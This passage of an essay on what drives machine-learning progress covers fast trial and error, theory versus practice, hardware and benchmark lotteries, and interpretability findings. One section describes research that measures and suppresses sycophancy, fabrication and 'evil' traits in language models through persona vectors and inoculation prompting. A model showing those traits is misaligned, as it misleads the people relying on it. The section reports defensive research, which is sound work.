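The students' method was fast trial and error. They tested each idea with one run, which eliminated about a third of the ideas, and usually gave the rest eight runs. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by a hobbyist who set many of the 2025 records, recommends the same approach. At first he tried to predict whether an idea would succeed. Later he preferred to check only that it was plausible and then test it as soon as possible, because he learned most from explaining the result.

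METR's analysis suggests that contestants have been better at finding and combining existing ideas than at producing new ones. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it another 3.0 times faster, and inventions another 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31. Inventions became more common once contestants had used up the obvious existing ideas. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, but a third of later records were inventions. AI agents have also taken part, sharing credit with humans for four records, and Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs in which agents worked alone on a version of the task.

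None of this shows how much of the progress came from short runs, because there was no slow version of the same contest. The closest comparison is a second track with a model almost three times as large and runs that were about ten times as long. Between January and April 2025, contestants cut the larger model's record by 16%, from 29.3 to 24.5 minutes, while the small model's record fell by only 2%. The comparison is weak because the larger model had received much less attention and the organisers allowed an extra compiler setting partway through, but it gives no sign that half-hour runs held contestants back.

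Fast testing also left some things unexplained. The hobbyist noticed that the program ran more slowly with 56 or 72 of a certain kind of adjustable number than with 64. He suspected this was because of how the chips read memory, but he used 64 without knowing for sure.

### The charge of alchemy

Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had complained about this habit years earlier. In 2017, NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, gave them its test-of-time award for a 2007 paper. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made real advances in metalworking, glass and medicine, he said, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing apps but not for systems used in health care.

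*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises the charge as a growing reliance on "tricks" or "hacks" that work well but are poorly understood. In one of Rahimi's examples, a colleague's model stopped working almost completely after another team changed how TensorFlow rounded numbers. Rounding should be a minor detail, and Rahimi argued that nobody had a theory that would have predicted the failure.

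Another example was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training and often makes training much faster. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn, which makes learning harder for that layer. Rahimi objected that people repeated this explanation without much evidence. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested it by adding noise after the normalisation step, so that the inputs shifted even more than usual. The networks still trained well, and the researchers concluded that batch normalisation helps mainly by making the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. By then engineers had used the method successfully for three years, probably with the wrong explanation of why it worked.

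Rahimi also showed a very simple network, with two layers and no nonlinear steps. When he trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, the loss fell quickly and then almost stopped falling. An older method that also accounts for curvature brought the loss down to nearly zero, though most people would assume from the first result that the network had learned all it could. If people can misread such a simple network, they can presumably misread a large one too.

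Rahimi and colleagues collected more cases the following year. In one, researchers had removed many of the extra parts from a leading translation program and it translated better, so its designers can't have known what those parts did. François Chollet, then at Google, complained at the time that people picked learning rates by folklore.

The practical argument for understanding is that researchers who know why a method works can predict when it will fail and know what to change when it does. Without that understanding, they may still find a fix by trial and error, but they have to start again with each new problem. They may also keep useless parts for years, because removing a part is risky when nobody knows what it does.

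In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht say they meant alchemy "not as a pejorative" but as a method that gets practical results. They wanted more simple theorems and simple experiments, not an end to experimenting. Recht suggested copying physicists, who often reduce a problem to a toy version. Experiments like these can be very fast, and they isolate a cause, whereas most contest entries only try to improve a score.

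### Building a theory of deep learning

Theorists have since made progress in several ways, including by studying networks simple enough to solve exactly. In 2013 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed that networks like Rahimi's two-layer example learn the patterns in their data one at a time, strongest first. The time each pattern takes is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, so a pattern ten times weaker takes about ten times as long. This explains why the loss can stay flat for a long time and then drop again, and why a flat curve is poor evidence that learning has finished.

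Other researchers measure real networks and look for regularities that a theory should explain. Suppose the loss is a bowl with curvature λ, and x is the distance from the bottom. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. The distance shrinks only if λ is less than 2/η, and if λ is greater, each step overshoots by more than the last. Textbooks therefore advised a learning rate small enough to keep λ under this limit. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the curvature during training and found that it typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there, while the loss keeps falling, though unevenly. The networks trained successfully in conditions that the textbook analysis treated as unstable. Theorists needed this measurement before they could start working on why that happens.

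Theory can also replace experiments. The best learning rate usually changes as a network gets wider, so a value found on a small model may be wrong for a large one. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out mathematically how to scale a network's settings so that the best learning rate stays about the same. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which did better than the published version of the larger model. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model once.

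Muon also came partly from theory. Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had been studying an existing optimizer mathematically and suggested the kind of repeated formula that Muon uses. Jordan says their draft prompted him to try it. He then found the formula's coefficients by experiment, mostly in an earlier speed contest for image recognition. Theory or fast testing alone probably would not have produced Muon as quickly.

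These successes are still limited. The exact solutions apply to networks much simpler than the ones companies use, and the scaling rule gives good settings for a design that somebody has already chosen. Researchers built the Transformer without deriving it from a theory of learning, and found that it worked when they tried it on translation.

### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Facebook at the time, replied to Rahimi within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the charge of alchemy insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is valuable but said that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He argued that theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

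LeCun also thinks insisting on theory is dangerous. By his account, researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would reach a good solution, even though it did in practice. They turned to methods that had stronger theoretical guarantees but worked less well. He compares this to searching for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

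*Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) finds LeCun's points important but says that he argued against things Rahimi hadn't said. This seems fair, since Rahimi hadn't proposed giving up methods that lack a theory. LeCun's account of the lost decade is also incomplete. Dean, who wrote his undergraduate thesis on neural networks in 1990, says that they weren't yet the best choice for many problems because researchers lacked data and computing power. He had hoped that 64 processors would be enough, but it took about a hundred thousand times as much computing power. If Dean is right, more tolerance for unexplained methods would have kept more people working on neural networks, but the networks wouldn't have succeeded much sooner.

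### Did the inventions come first?

LeCun gives five historical examples, and some support him better than others.

The steam engine is his best example. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712 and James Watt greatly improved it in the 1760s, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. Physicists who developed Carnot's work showed that an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 180 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, this is 1 − 313/453, or 31%. Engineers now knew that hotter steam would help and that no mechanism could beat the limit. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel used Carnot's theory to design a better engine. He had to give up parts of his original plan, but his 1897 engine reached about 26%, much better than the steam engines of the time.

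The telescope also fits the trial-and-error view fairly well. Dutch spectacle-makers had one by 1608, and Johannes Kepler explained how it worked in 1611. Scholars had studied light and vision for centuries, but they hadn't used this knowledge to design a telescope. Kepler's explanation immediately led him to a different arrangement of lenses with a wider view. Theory made a bigger difference to microscopes. Carl Zeiss's workshop matched lenses by trial and error until the physicist Ernst Abbe began calculating the designs. In 1873 Abbe also showed that an ordinary light microscope can't separate details much smaller than half the wavelength of light, so lens-makers knew where better polishing would stop helping.

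The aeroplane is a mixed case. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, before physicists had a satisfactory theory of how wings produce lift, but they did use a formula to calculate it. Their 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, so they suspected the published numbers in the formula. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings in a couple of months, which would have taken many years with full-sized gliders. This example supports the speed view at least as well as it supports LeCun's view, but the Wrights knew what to measure because they already had a formula with a wrong number in it.

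Radio is a poor example. It did come before information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. But James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves from his equations in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz was testing Maxwell's theory when he produced them two decades later. Without the theory, people might not have looked for the waves for a long time. What Shannon added was a limit on how fast anyone can send data reliably:

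C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here B is the range of frequencies available and S/N is the strength of the signal compared with the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 Hz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Shannon proved that engineers could make errors as rare as they liked at any fixed rate below this limit. They had generally assumed that they could reduce errors only by sending data more and more slowly.

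LeCun's last example, the computer, is the weakest because the central idea came before the machine. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computing machine mathematically in 1936, several years before anyone built an electronic one. Most of computer science did come later, though, and historians disagree about how much the first engineers relied on Turing's paper.

Five hand-picked examples can't establish that inventions "almost always" come first, and there are clear counterexamples. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nine years before he and Enrico Fermi's team achieved one in a reactor. The five examples do show that engineers can make a great deal of progress without a full theory. They also show that theory often reveals things that would be hard to learn from more testing, especially limits on what is possible.

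### When a trial doesn't reveal failure

Trial and error also needs trials that show whether something worked. The Wrights could measure lift, and speedrun contestants can measure loss. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, whose author teaches cryptography, compares alchemy to code-making before Shannon and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who helped found modern cryptography in the 1970s. Inventors who failed to break their own codes couldn't tell whether the codes were secure or they hadn't thought of the right attack. People considered the Vigenère cipher unbreakable for about three centuries, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general method of breaking it in 1863. More trials by its users wouldn't necessarily have revealed the weakness. Shannon, by contrast, proved that a perfectly secret code needs a key at least as long as the message.

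The same issue came up in the discussion of *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The hobbyist said he worked on making models more capable because he could see immediately from the results when an idea was bad. A commenter replied that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has no such signal, and that this is much of why it is difficult.

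## The view that available tools decide which ideas get tried

Researchers tend to run the experiments that their machines and software make easy. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea can lose because it doesn't suit them.

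Her earliest case is the analytical engine, which Charles Babbage designed in 1837. In principle, its user could have programmed it to do any calculation. Babbage never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precisely enough. After his death, his son Henry built part of the machine, but no continuous line of work led from there to modern computers. Engineers had to rediscover ideas such as conditional branching (choosing the next step according to an earlier result) about a century later. Precision may not have been the main obstacle, though. Babbage had also lost his government funding, and in 1991 the Science Museum in London built a working version of a simpler calculator from his drawings, using parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could make.

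Hooker's main example is the delay in adopting neural networks. By 1989 researchers had most of the necessary methods, including backpropagation, which works out how to change each weight, but deep networks (those with many layers) weren't widely accepted for roughly another two decades. She mostly blames the ordinary processor, or CPU. A neural network mainly multiplies large grids of numbers, which means doing many simple calculations at once, while a CPU handled instructions largely in sequence and fetched its data through a narrow channel. Most of the specialised AI machines of the 1980s and early 1990s were designed for programs made of logical rules. LISP and Prolog, the languages that AI students learned, were also designed for such programs, and writing a neural network in either was awkward. Deep networks became practical only after researchers began using graphics chips made for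 video games.

Dean recalls that neural networks needed far more computing power than he had in 1990, which supports this account. But it also means that people who called deep networks impractical in the 1990s were right at the time. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), many researchers also thought the networks lacked theoretical elegance, an objection unrelated to computing power.

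Hooker expects the lottery to matter more in future. For decades, general-purpose chips got faster for every kind of program. Chipmakers now gain speed by designing for particular operations, especially matrix multiplication. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, and it is profitable only if people use it for more than about three years. Designers therefore concentrate on the models that companies already run, and unusual ideas become more expensive to try relative to common ones.

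### The price of an unusual idea

Paul Barham and Michael Isard, also at Google, ran into this problem when they worked on capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising images. A capsule outputs several numbers instead of the single number an ordinary neuron outputs. The inventors wanted capsules to represent an object as a hierarchy of parts and to cope better with rotated objects.

Capsules ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) attributes this to the way programmers use these chips. The chips run kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation. Engineers carefully tune a few kernels for common operations, and a researcher who needs a different operation faces what Barham and Isard call a "performance cliff".

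In one test of software that writes kernels automatically, an hour's search produced a kernel for an ordinary image operation that was eight times slower than the best. In another, the software beat a hand-written kernel after about 17 minutes, but a full model may need many kernels. The fastest way to run capsules was to assemble them from existing operations, even though this involved copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

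Hooker also worked on *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which studied a related problem, the difficulty of moving ordinary code from one type of chip to another. The study tested three popular programming libraries on GPUs and TPUs. For each library, it ran the library's own tests on 63 to 65 functions, made up of the 20 most used and a random sample of the rest.

| Library | Functions failing on GPU | Functions failing on TPU | Functions slower on TPU than on GPU |
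|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

The failures include functions that passed only some of their tests. Functions failed most often because nobody had written the necessary kernel. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones, and 46% of PyTorch's top 20 failed on the TPU. Of the PyTorch functions that could be compared, 81.4% became more than ten times slower. A sorting function went from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds, about 6,000 times slower, while a standard image convolution took about 1.5 times as long. This difference fits Barham and Isard's explanation, because convolution is one of the operations that engineers have tuned most.

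These slowdowns are probably larger than those in real projects. Mince and colleagues ran short tests of single functions, so startup and data-transfer delays mattered more than they would in a long training run. The software they tested is also three or four years old. JAX did well because Google designed it with TPUs in mind, so much of the slowdown depends on whether someone has done the work to support a chip. The tests also used existing functions, so they don't measure how many new ideas researchers abandoned.

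AI agents can now do some of that work. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that one system, AKO, beat expert-written kernels on 9 of 10 families of operations on Nvidia's B200 chip, though the experts' kernels were for language models already in commercial use. In *KernelShift* (2026), agents writing kernels for Arm processors could match or beat production kernels on established types of instruction, but they struggled with SME2, a newer type that requires a different style of programming. That finding rests on only 20 kernels. If it holds more widely, agents will save the most effort on work that resembles what people have already done, and unusual ideas will still take relatively more effort to try.

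### How a judgement of infeasibility sustains itself

Barham and Isard describe a small deadlock in programming. Programmers usually refer to an array's dimensions by number, though names such as "height" would make their code easier to read. Language designers find names hard to try because existing kernels expect the dimensions in a fixed order, and kernel engineers have little reason to support names because the languages don't use them.

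A line of research can get stuck because its tools are poor. Researchers try an idea with tools made for something else, find it slow and conclude that it is impractical. Few others then try it, so nobody builds a chip, a kernel or a dataset for it. Anyone who comes back to it with the same tools gets similarly slow results, which seem to confirm the original judgement. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, say of alternative hardware that "it's not supported because no one's using it", and that no one uses it because it isn't supported. Each person's decision may still be sensible, since an engineer with limited time should usually write a kernel that many people want.

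A method's popularity can also lead to better tools for it. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, describe how the popularity of deep learning led Google and Facebook to write easy-to-use software for it and chipmakers to design for it, which helped more researchers adopt it. Before that, few researchers tried deep networks. Nobody entered one in the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet, which won in 2012, was the only one entered that year.

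Slow experiments make it harder to correct a wrong judgement. Suppose an idea has a 5% chance of working on each independent attempt. On average it will need 1/0.05, or 20, attempts, which take 60 weeks at three weeks each but only 20 days at one day each. Some researchers will need much longer, because the chance that the first 20 attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Few people will wait that long. A researcher who can spare 12 weeks can make four three-week attempts and has a 19% chance of success. If each attempt takes one day, the same researcher can make 84 attempts and has a 99% chance.

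The failures also tell the two researchers different amounts. Say that both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the idea works at this 5% rate and a 50% chance that it can't work at all. After n failures, the probability that the idea is workable is

P = 0.95ⁿ / (0.95ⁿ + 1)

After four failures, the probability that the idea works is 45%, so the slow researcher has learned very little. After 84 failures it is about 1%, and the fast researcher has good reason to give up. Both might report that they spent three months on the idea and it didn't work.

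Real attempts are rarely independent. If every attempt fails because the chip runs out of memory, twenty failures are no more evidence against the idea than one. Researchers also learn from their mistakes, so later attempts may have a better chance than earlier ones.

### What can be scored gets pursued

Benchmarks can steer research much as chips do. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace benchmarks' influence using 45 interviews and counts of 90,000 AI papers.

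Until the 1980s, the American military research agency DARPA gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remember these grants as "patient money". Researchers demonstrated their systems on toy problems, and a demonstration succeeded if it astonished the audience. Some DARPA managers couldn't assess the work themselves, and judged it partly by how nervous the speaker looked and how other researchers reacted.

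In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed contests in speech recognition. Teams would transcribe recordings that their systems had never processed, the most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. The company BBN entered a statistical method called a hidden Markov model, which narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. The following year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical method beat the rules decisively.

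Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The models won acceptance after contests scored their results, which settled an argument that debate had not resolved. Other parts of AI soon copied the contests. Koch and Peterson credit benchmarks with much of the field's later speed, because researchers could see at once whether a method was better, without waiting for peer review or agreement on a theory.

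They also think benchmarks narrowed the field. In the 1990s, papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so researchers had a reason to develop methods that learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these plots. If a researcher needs a record score to publish, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best method. After 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while the number on other methods stayed roughly flat.

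The choice of test can determine which method wins. Suppose method A scores 80% after 1,000 training examples and 85% after a million, while method B scores 60% and 95%. A contest with a million examples favours B, but a hospital with 1,000 patient records would be better off with A. Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet encouraged researchers to compare methods where data and computing power were plentiful, which is where deep learning does best. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) found that choosing different tasks could significantly change how methods ranked.

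The paper counts don't prove that researchers neglected good methods, since people leaving an inferior method would produce the same pattern. Koch and Peterson also attribute deep learning's dominance partly to cheap computing, large datasets and corporate money. They say other methods couldn't exploit graphics chips or larger datasets as well, which sounds like a real weakness in those methods.

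### The case for following cheap computation

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the strongest case that such winners deserve to win. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Computation keeps getting much cheaper, so a method that continues to improve with more of it will eventually overtake one that doesn't. Many chess researchers tried to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held researchers back.

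If he is right, it is a merit for a design to suit cheap computation. If one design costs a tenth as much to train as another, a team can afford ten times as many experiments with it, and users benefit from the lower cost too.

The Transformer shows how hard it can be to separate merit from luck. It compares every token in a passage with the others, so doubling the length of the passage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In the recurrent networks it replaced, doubling the length only about doubled the work, but the tokens had to be processed in order. A Transformer can process a whole training passage at once, mostly by matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs well. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that this fit with GPUs attracted better tools and more investment, but accepts that it doesn't prove any alternative was better.

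Sutton's argument works best against hand-coded knowledge and is less helpful for choosing between two learning methods that need different kinds of computation. Chips have made matrix multiplication exceptionally fast, so a method based on some other operation might gain just as much from each extra calculation and still lose because its calculations run more slowly. People can also change which calculations are fast. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them.

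Still, researchers are probably right to dismiss most of the ideas they consider infeasible. Only one in 35 of the changes that Karpathy's agent tried in five-minute tests was an improvement, and building special tools for the rest would have been wasted effort.

Capsule networks, Hooker's present-day example, may well belong with the 34. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that nobody had made the original design work on reasonably large datasets, despite major efforts. It also reports that the networks lacked the hierarchy of parts that was their main idea, a flaw that faster kernels wouldn't have fixed. Hooker had avoided claiming that capsules were the future of computer vision, and her point about how hard they were to test still stands. Better tools might have let researchers reject the design sooner than six years after its invention.

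### Telling neglect from sound selection

Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Like Krauss's discoveries, her historical cases are all ideas that proved right, so they can't show how many rejected ideas were good.

A record of past attempts would help researchers judge an idea, if it included how many attempts there were, how different they were and what tools people used. Dozens of varied failures with good tools are strong evidence against an idea, unlike a handful of slow attempts all stopped by the same software problem.

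To remove the advantage of better tools, researchers can also train an unusual method and the usual one on the same data for the same number of steps, using models small enough that the slower method finishes, and ignore the time taken. If the unusual method still does worse, poor tools probably aren't the reason. If it does better, researchers can estimate how much faster it would have to run to be worth using. For example, if it needs half as many steps as the usual method but each step takes eight times as long, training takes four times as long. A kernel that made each step more than four times faster would then make it the faster method, provided that the result holds for larger models.

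The most direct evidence would come from a tool that became cheap for unrelated reasons, as graphics chips did because of games. Researchers could retest all the ideas that people had set aside for lack of that tool and see what share now worked. They would need to list these ideas before the tool became cheap, because otherwise they would mostly remember the successes.

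## Has looking inside networks led to better networks?

If observation tools drive progress in AI, researchers should sometimes have looked inside a network, noticed something and built a better network because of it. This has happened a few times. It is harder to judge whether they needed the observation or would soon have made the same change by trial and error.

### Faulty filters in an image network

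One of the oldest and clearest cases is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which examined AlexNet, the winner of the previous year's ImageNet contest. Zeiler and Fergus complained that without a clear understanding of such networks, improving them comes down to trial and error.

AlexNet's first layer slides filters across the image. Each filter is an 11-by-11-pixel grid of weights that responds when the patch beneath it matches its pattern. The filter moves 4 pixels from one patch to the next, a distance called the stride.

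First-layer filters are tiny images, so anyone can view them directly. For deeper layers, Zeiler and Fergus built a tool that ran the network backwards. They picked one response in a layer, set all the others in that layer to zero and passed the result back through a reversed version of each step. One step, pooling, keeps only the largest value in each small region, so it can't be reversed exactly. They recorded where each largest value had been and put it back there. This produced a picture of whatever in the image had caused the response.

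The pictures showed two faults. Most first-layer filters had learned either very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer contained aliasing, the false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart, as when a striped shirt shimmers on television. Zeiler and Fergus blamed the aliasing on the large stride. They shrank the filters to 7×7 and halved the stride to 2. Their own copy of AlexNet left the right label out of its five best guesses for 18.1% of images, a measure called top-5 error. The new network's top-5 error was 16.5%.

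Some of that gain may have come from another change. AlexNet was split across two GPUs and lacked many of the connections in layers three to five, which Zeiler and Fergus added. They reported no run with the new filters alone. Widening those three layers cut the error further, to 16.0%, but researchers could think of that change without visualizing the network.

Trial and error would probably have found the change too, since filter size and stride are two numbers to vary. By 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford were using 3×3 filters with a stride of 1, and their contest entry had an error of 7.3%. They mentioned the smaller filters of the previous year's best entries, but mainly compared networks of different depths. Still, the visualisation probably saved months. A training run took about 12 days on one GPU, so testing four filter sizes with three strides would have taken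 144 days, while the pictures narrowed the search to a single change.

### Induction heads and the rivals of the Transformer

In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic worked out how small Transformers continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later contains "Ada" again. An attention head in an early layer has already marked each token with information about the token before it, so the position of "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came just before it. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer attends mostly to positions that follow an "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace". The researchers named this later head an induction head.

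Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in a short period early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text. One-layer models don't form them, because they have no earlier layer to add the information. To test whether this was the reason, the researchers changed the design. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and they let each head mix a token's key with that of the token before it:

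k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns for each head. With this change, one-layer models went through the same sudden improvement, and two-layer models went through it earlier. The change helped, as the researchers had predicted from their explanation. They made it to test that explanation, not to design commercial models.

Induction heads had more practical influence on the Transformer's rivals. State-space models keep a running summary of the text, so the computation they need grows much more slowly with length than a Transformer's. In 2022 they were still worse than Transformers at language. To find out why, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks. One was based on what induction heads do, and required recalling what followed a special token earlier in the sequence. The other was associative recall,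 in which the model reads a list of pairs and must complete one of them. Attention scored 100% on both, while S4D, an existing state-space model, scored 35.6% on the induction task and 86.0% on associative recall.

The researchers then designed a layer, H3, to do what these models couldn't:

output = q × M(shift(k) × v)

The shift moves each token's key one place along, so multiplying by v links each token to the one before it. M is a long-term memory that accumulates these links, and multiplying by q retrieves the link that matches the current token. H3 therefore follows roughly the same steps as an induction head, without comparing every pair of tokens. It scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks. On web text, it had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.9 for S4D and 20.6 for a Transformer. A version with two attention layers beat the Transformer, at 19.6.

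Michael Poli and colleagues used similar tasks a few months later to design Hyena, which replaces attention with long convolutions and gates. It matched a Transformer's quality with 20% less training compute on passages of about 2,000 tokens.

Looking inside networks wasn't strictly necessary for either design. Alex Graves and colleagues used associative recall as a test in 2014, long before anyone had described an induction head. The work on induction heads gave researchers a reason to believe that this toy task mattered for language. Such tasks allowed fast trial and error because they need only tiny models.

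The artificial tasks were also too easy. In 2023 Simran Arora and colleagues found that a Transformer with 70 million weights recalled earlier information in real text better than a Hyena-style model with 1.4 billion, even though such models could solve the artificial tasks perfectly. They traced 82% of the remaining gap to recall. Researchers had identified the right ability by looking inside networks, but they had tested it with tasks much simpler than ordinary text.

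### Attention sinks

An attention head scores each available token and converts the scores s into weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

A head's attention weights always add up to one, so even when no token is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues looked at the attention weights of several language models and found that much of the attention went to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens were. They called these tokens attention sinks.

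This explained a puzzling failure. To save memory in long conversations, engineers would keep only the most recent tokens, but the output became nonsense once the first token was dropped. Suppose a head gives 90% of its weight to the first token and spreads the other 10% over the rest. Without the first token, the same scores give every other token ten times as much weight, so a head that was contributing almost nothing now adds a lot of irrelevant information to the network.

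Xiao and colleagues' solution, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens along with the most recent ones. With room for 1,024 tokens, Llama 2's 13-billion-weight model had a perplexity of 5,158 on long books when it kept only the most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the most recent 1,020. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, which confirmed that their position mattered much more than their meaning. The method remained stable for up to four million tokens. However, it doesn't help a model remember the tokens it has dropped, and it fixes how people run a model without improving the model itself.

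Someone could have found this by trying a few rules for which tokens to keep. Longformer and BigBird, two models for long documents from 2020, already made some tokens visible from every position. But keeping the first tokens is an odd thing to try without a reason, because the opening words of a long book seem the least useful ones to keep. Looking inside the network gave researchers a reason, and it also suggested a more thorough solution, which is to let a head attend to nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, do this by adding a learned term to the bottom of the fraction that sets the attention weights, so the weights can add up to less than one.

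The gated attention of Zihan Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) looks like another descendant of this work, but the order of events was different. They compared about 30 ways of adding gates to attention, using models of up to 15 billion weights and as many as 3.5 trillion training tokens. The best was simple. If y is a head's output and x is the layer's input, the network calculates

y′ = y × σ(Wx)

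and the gate σ(Wx) can shrink the output towards zero when it isn't useful. This lowered perplexity by more than 0.2 and raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about two points. When the researchers then examined the attention weights, they found that the share going to the first token had fallen from 46.7% to 4.8%.

This success came mainly from trial and error, since the researchers chose the gate by comparing results. Knowing about attention sinks helped them explain why the gate worked and why it also helped with long texts. Alibaba used the gate in its Qwen3-Next model the same year.

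### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic in 2025, wanted to control how a model's character changes during training. They chose three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For each one, they collected responses from a model with instructions to show the trait and from the same model with instructions to avoid it. They averaged the internal activity h over each set and subtracted:

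v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

The result, v, is a persona vector. When the researchers fine-tuned models on various datasets, the shift in activity along v correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much the models then showed the trait.

To screen data before training, they measured how much further along v each example response lay than the response the model would have given anyway. A large difference predicted that training on the example would strengthen the trait. The method also flagged examples that a language model judge had passed. Some of these were responses to vague questions, and training on them tended to make a model invent facts.

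During training, the researchers steered the model towards the bad trait by adding the persona vector to its activity. The model could then fit the bad data without changing its weights much in that direction. When the researchers removed the vector after training, the model showed much less of the trait than it would have without the steering. It also lost little of its general ability, whereas suppressing the trait after training did more damage.

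A laboratory could get similar results by training a model on each dataset and testing the result, but that takes a training run for every dataset and doesn't identify the examples responsible. Steering also has an alternative that doesn't require looking inside the model. Later in 2025, two groups of researchers described "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behaviour. The model learns to associate the behaviour with the request, and shows less of it when nobody asks. Persona vectors are therefore useful but not essential. They were tested only on models with seven or eight billion weights, and the tests measured improvements in behaviour, not ability.

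In all four cases, then, researchers could have got much the same benefit some other way. By looking inside the networks, they learned which experiment to run or why a result had come out as it did. That can still be very useful, especially when a run takes 12 days.

### Advances made without looking inside

Most of the major advances in AI didn't come from looking inside networks. Residual connections, for example, came from comparing training curves. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft noticed that a network with 56 layers had a higher error than one with 20, even on its training images. Memorisation couldn't explain this, so the deeper network must have been harder to train. They let each block of layers add a correction to its input instead of replacing it (y = x + F(x)), and won that year's ImageNet contest with networks of up to 152 layers.

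Reinforcement learning has similarly raised reasoning scores. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0% by rewarding correct answers. Researchers needed a way to check the answers but did not need to examine the network's internal activity.

Some successful changes have no accepted explanation. In 2020 Noam Shazeer tested several gated layers for Transformers and offered no reason why they worked, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". One of these layers is now standard in large language models.

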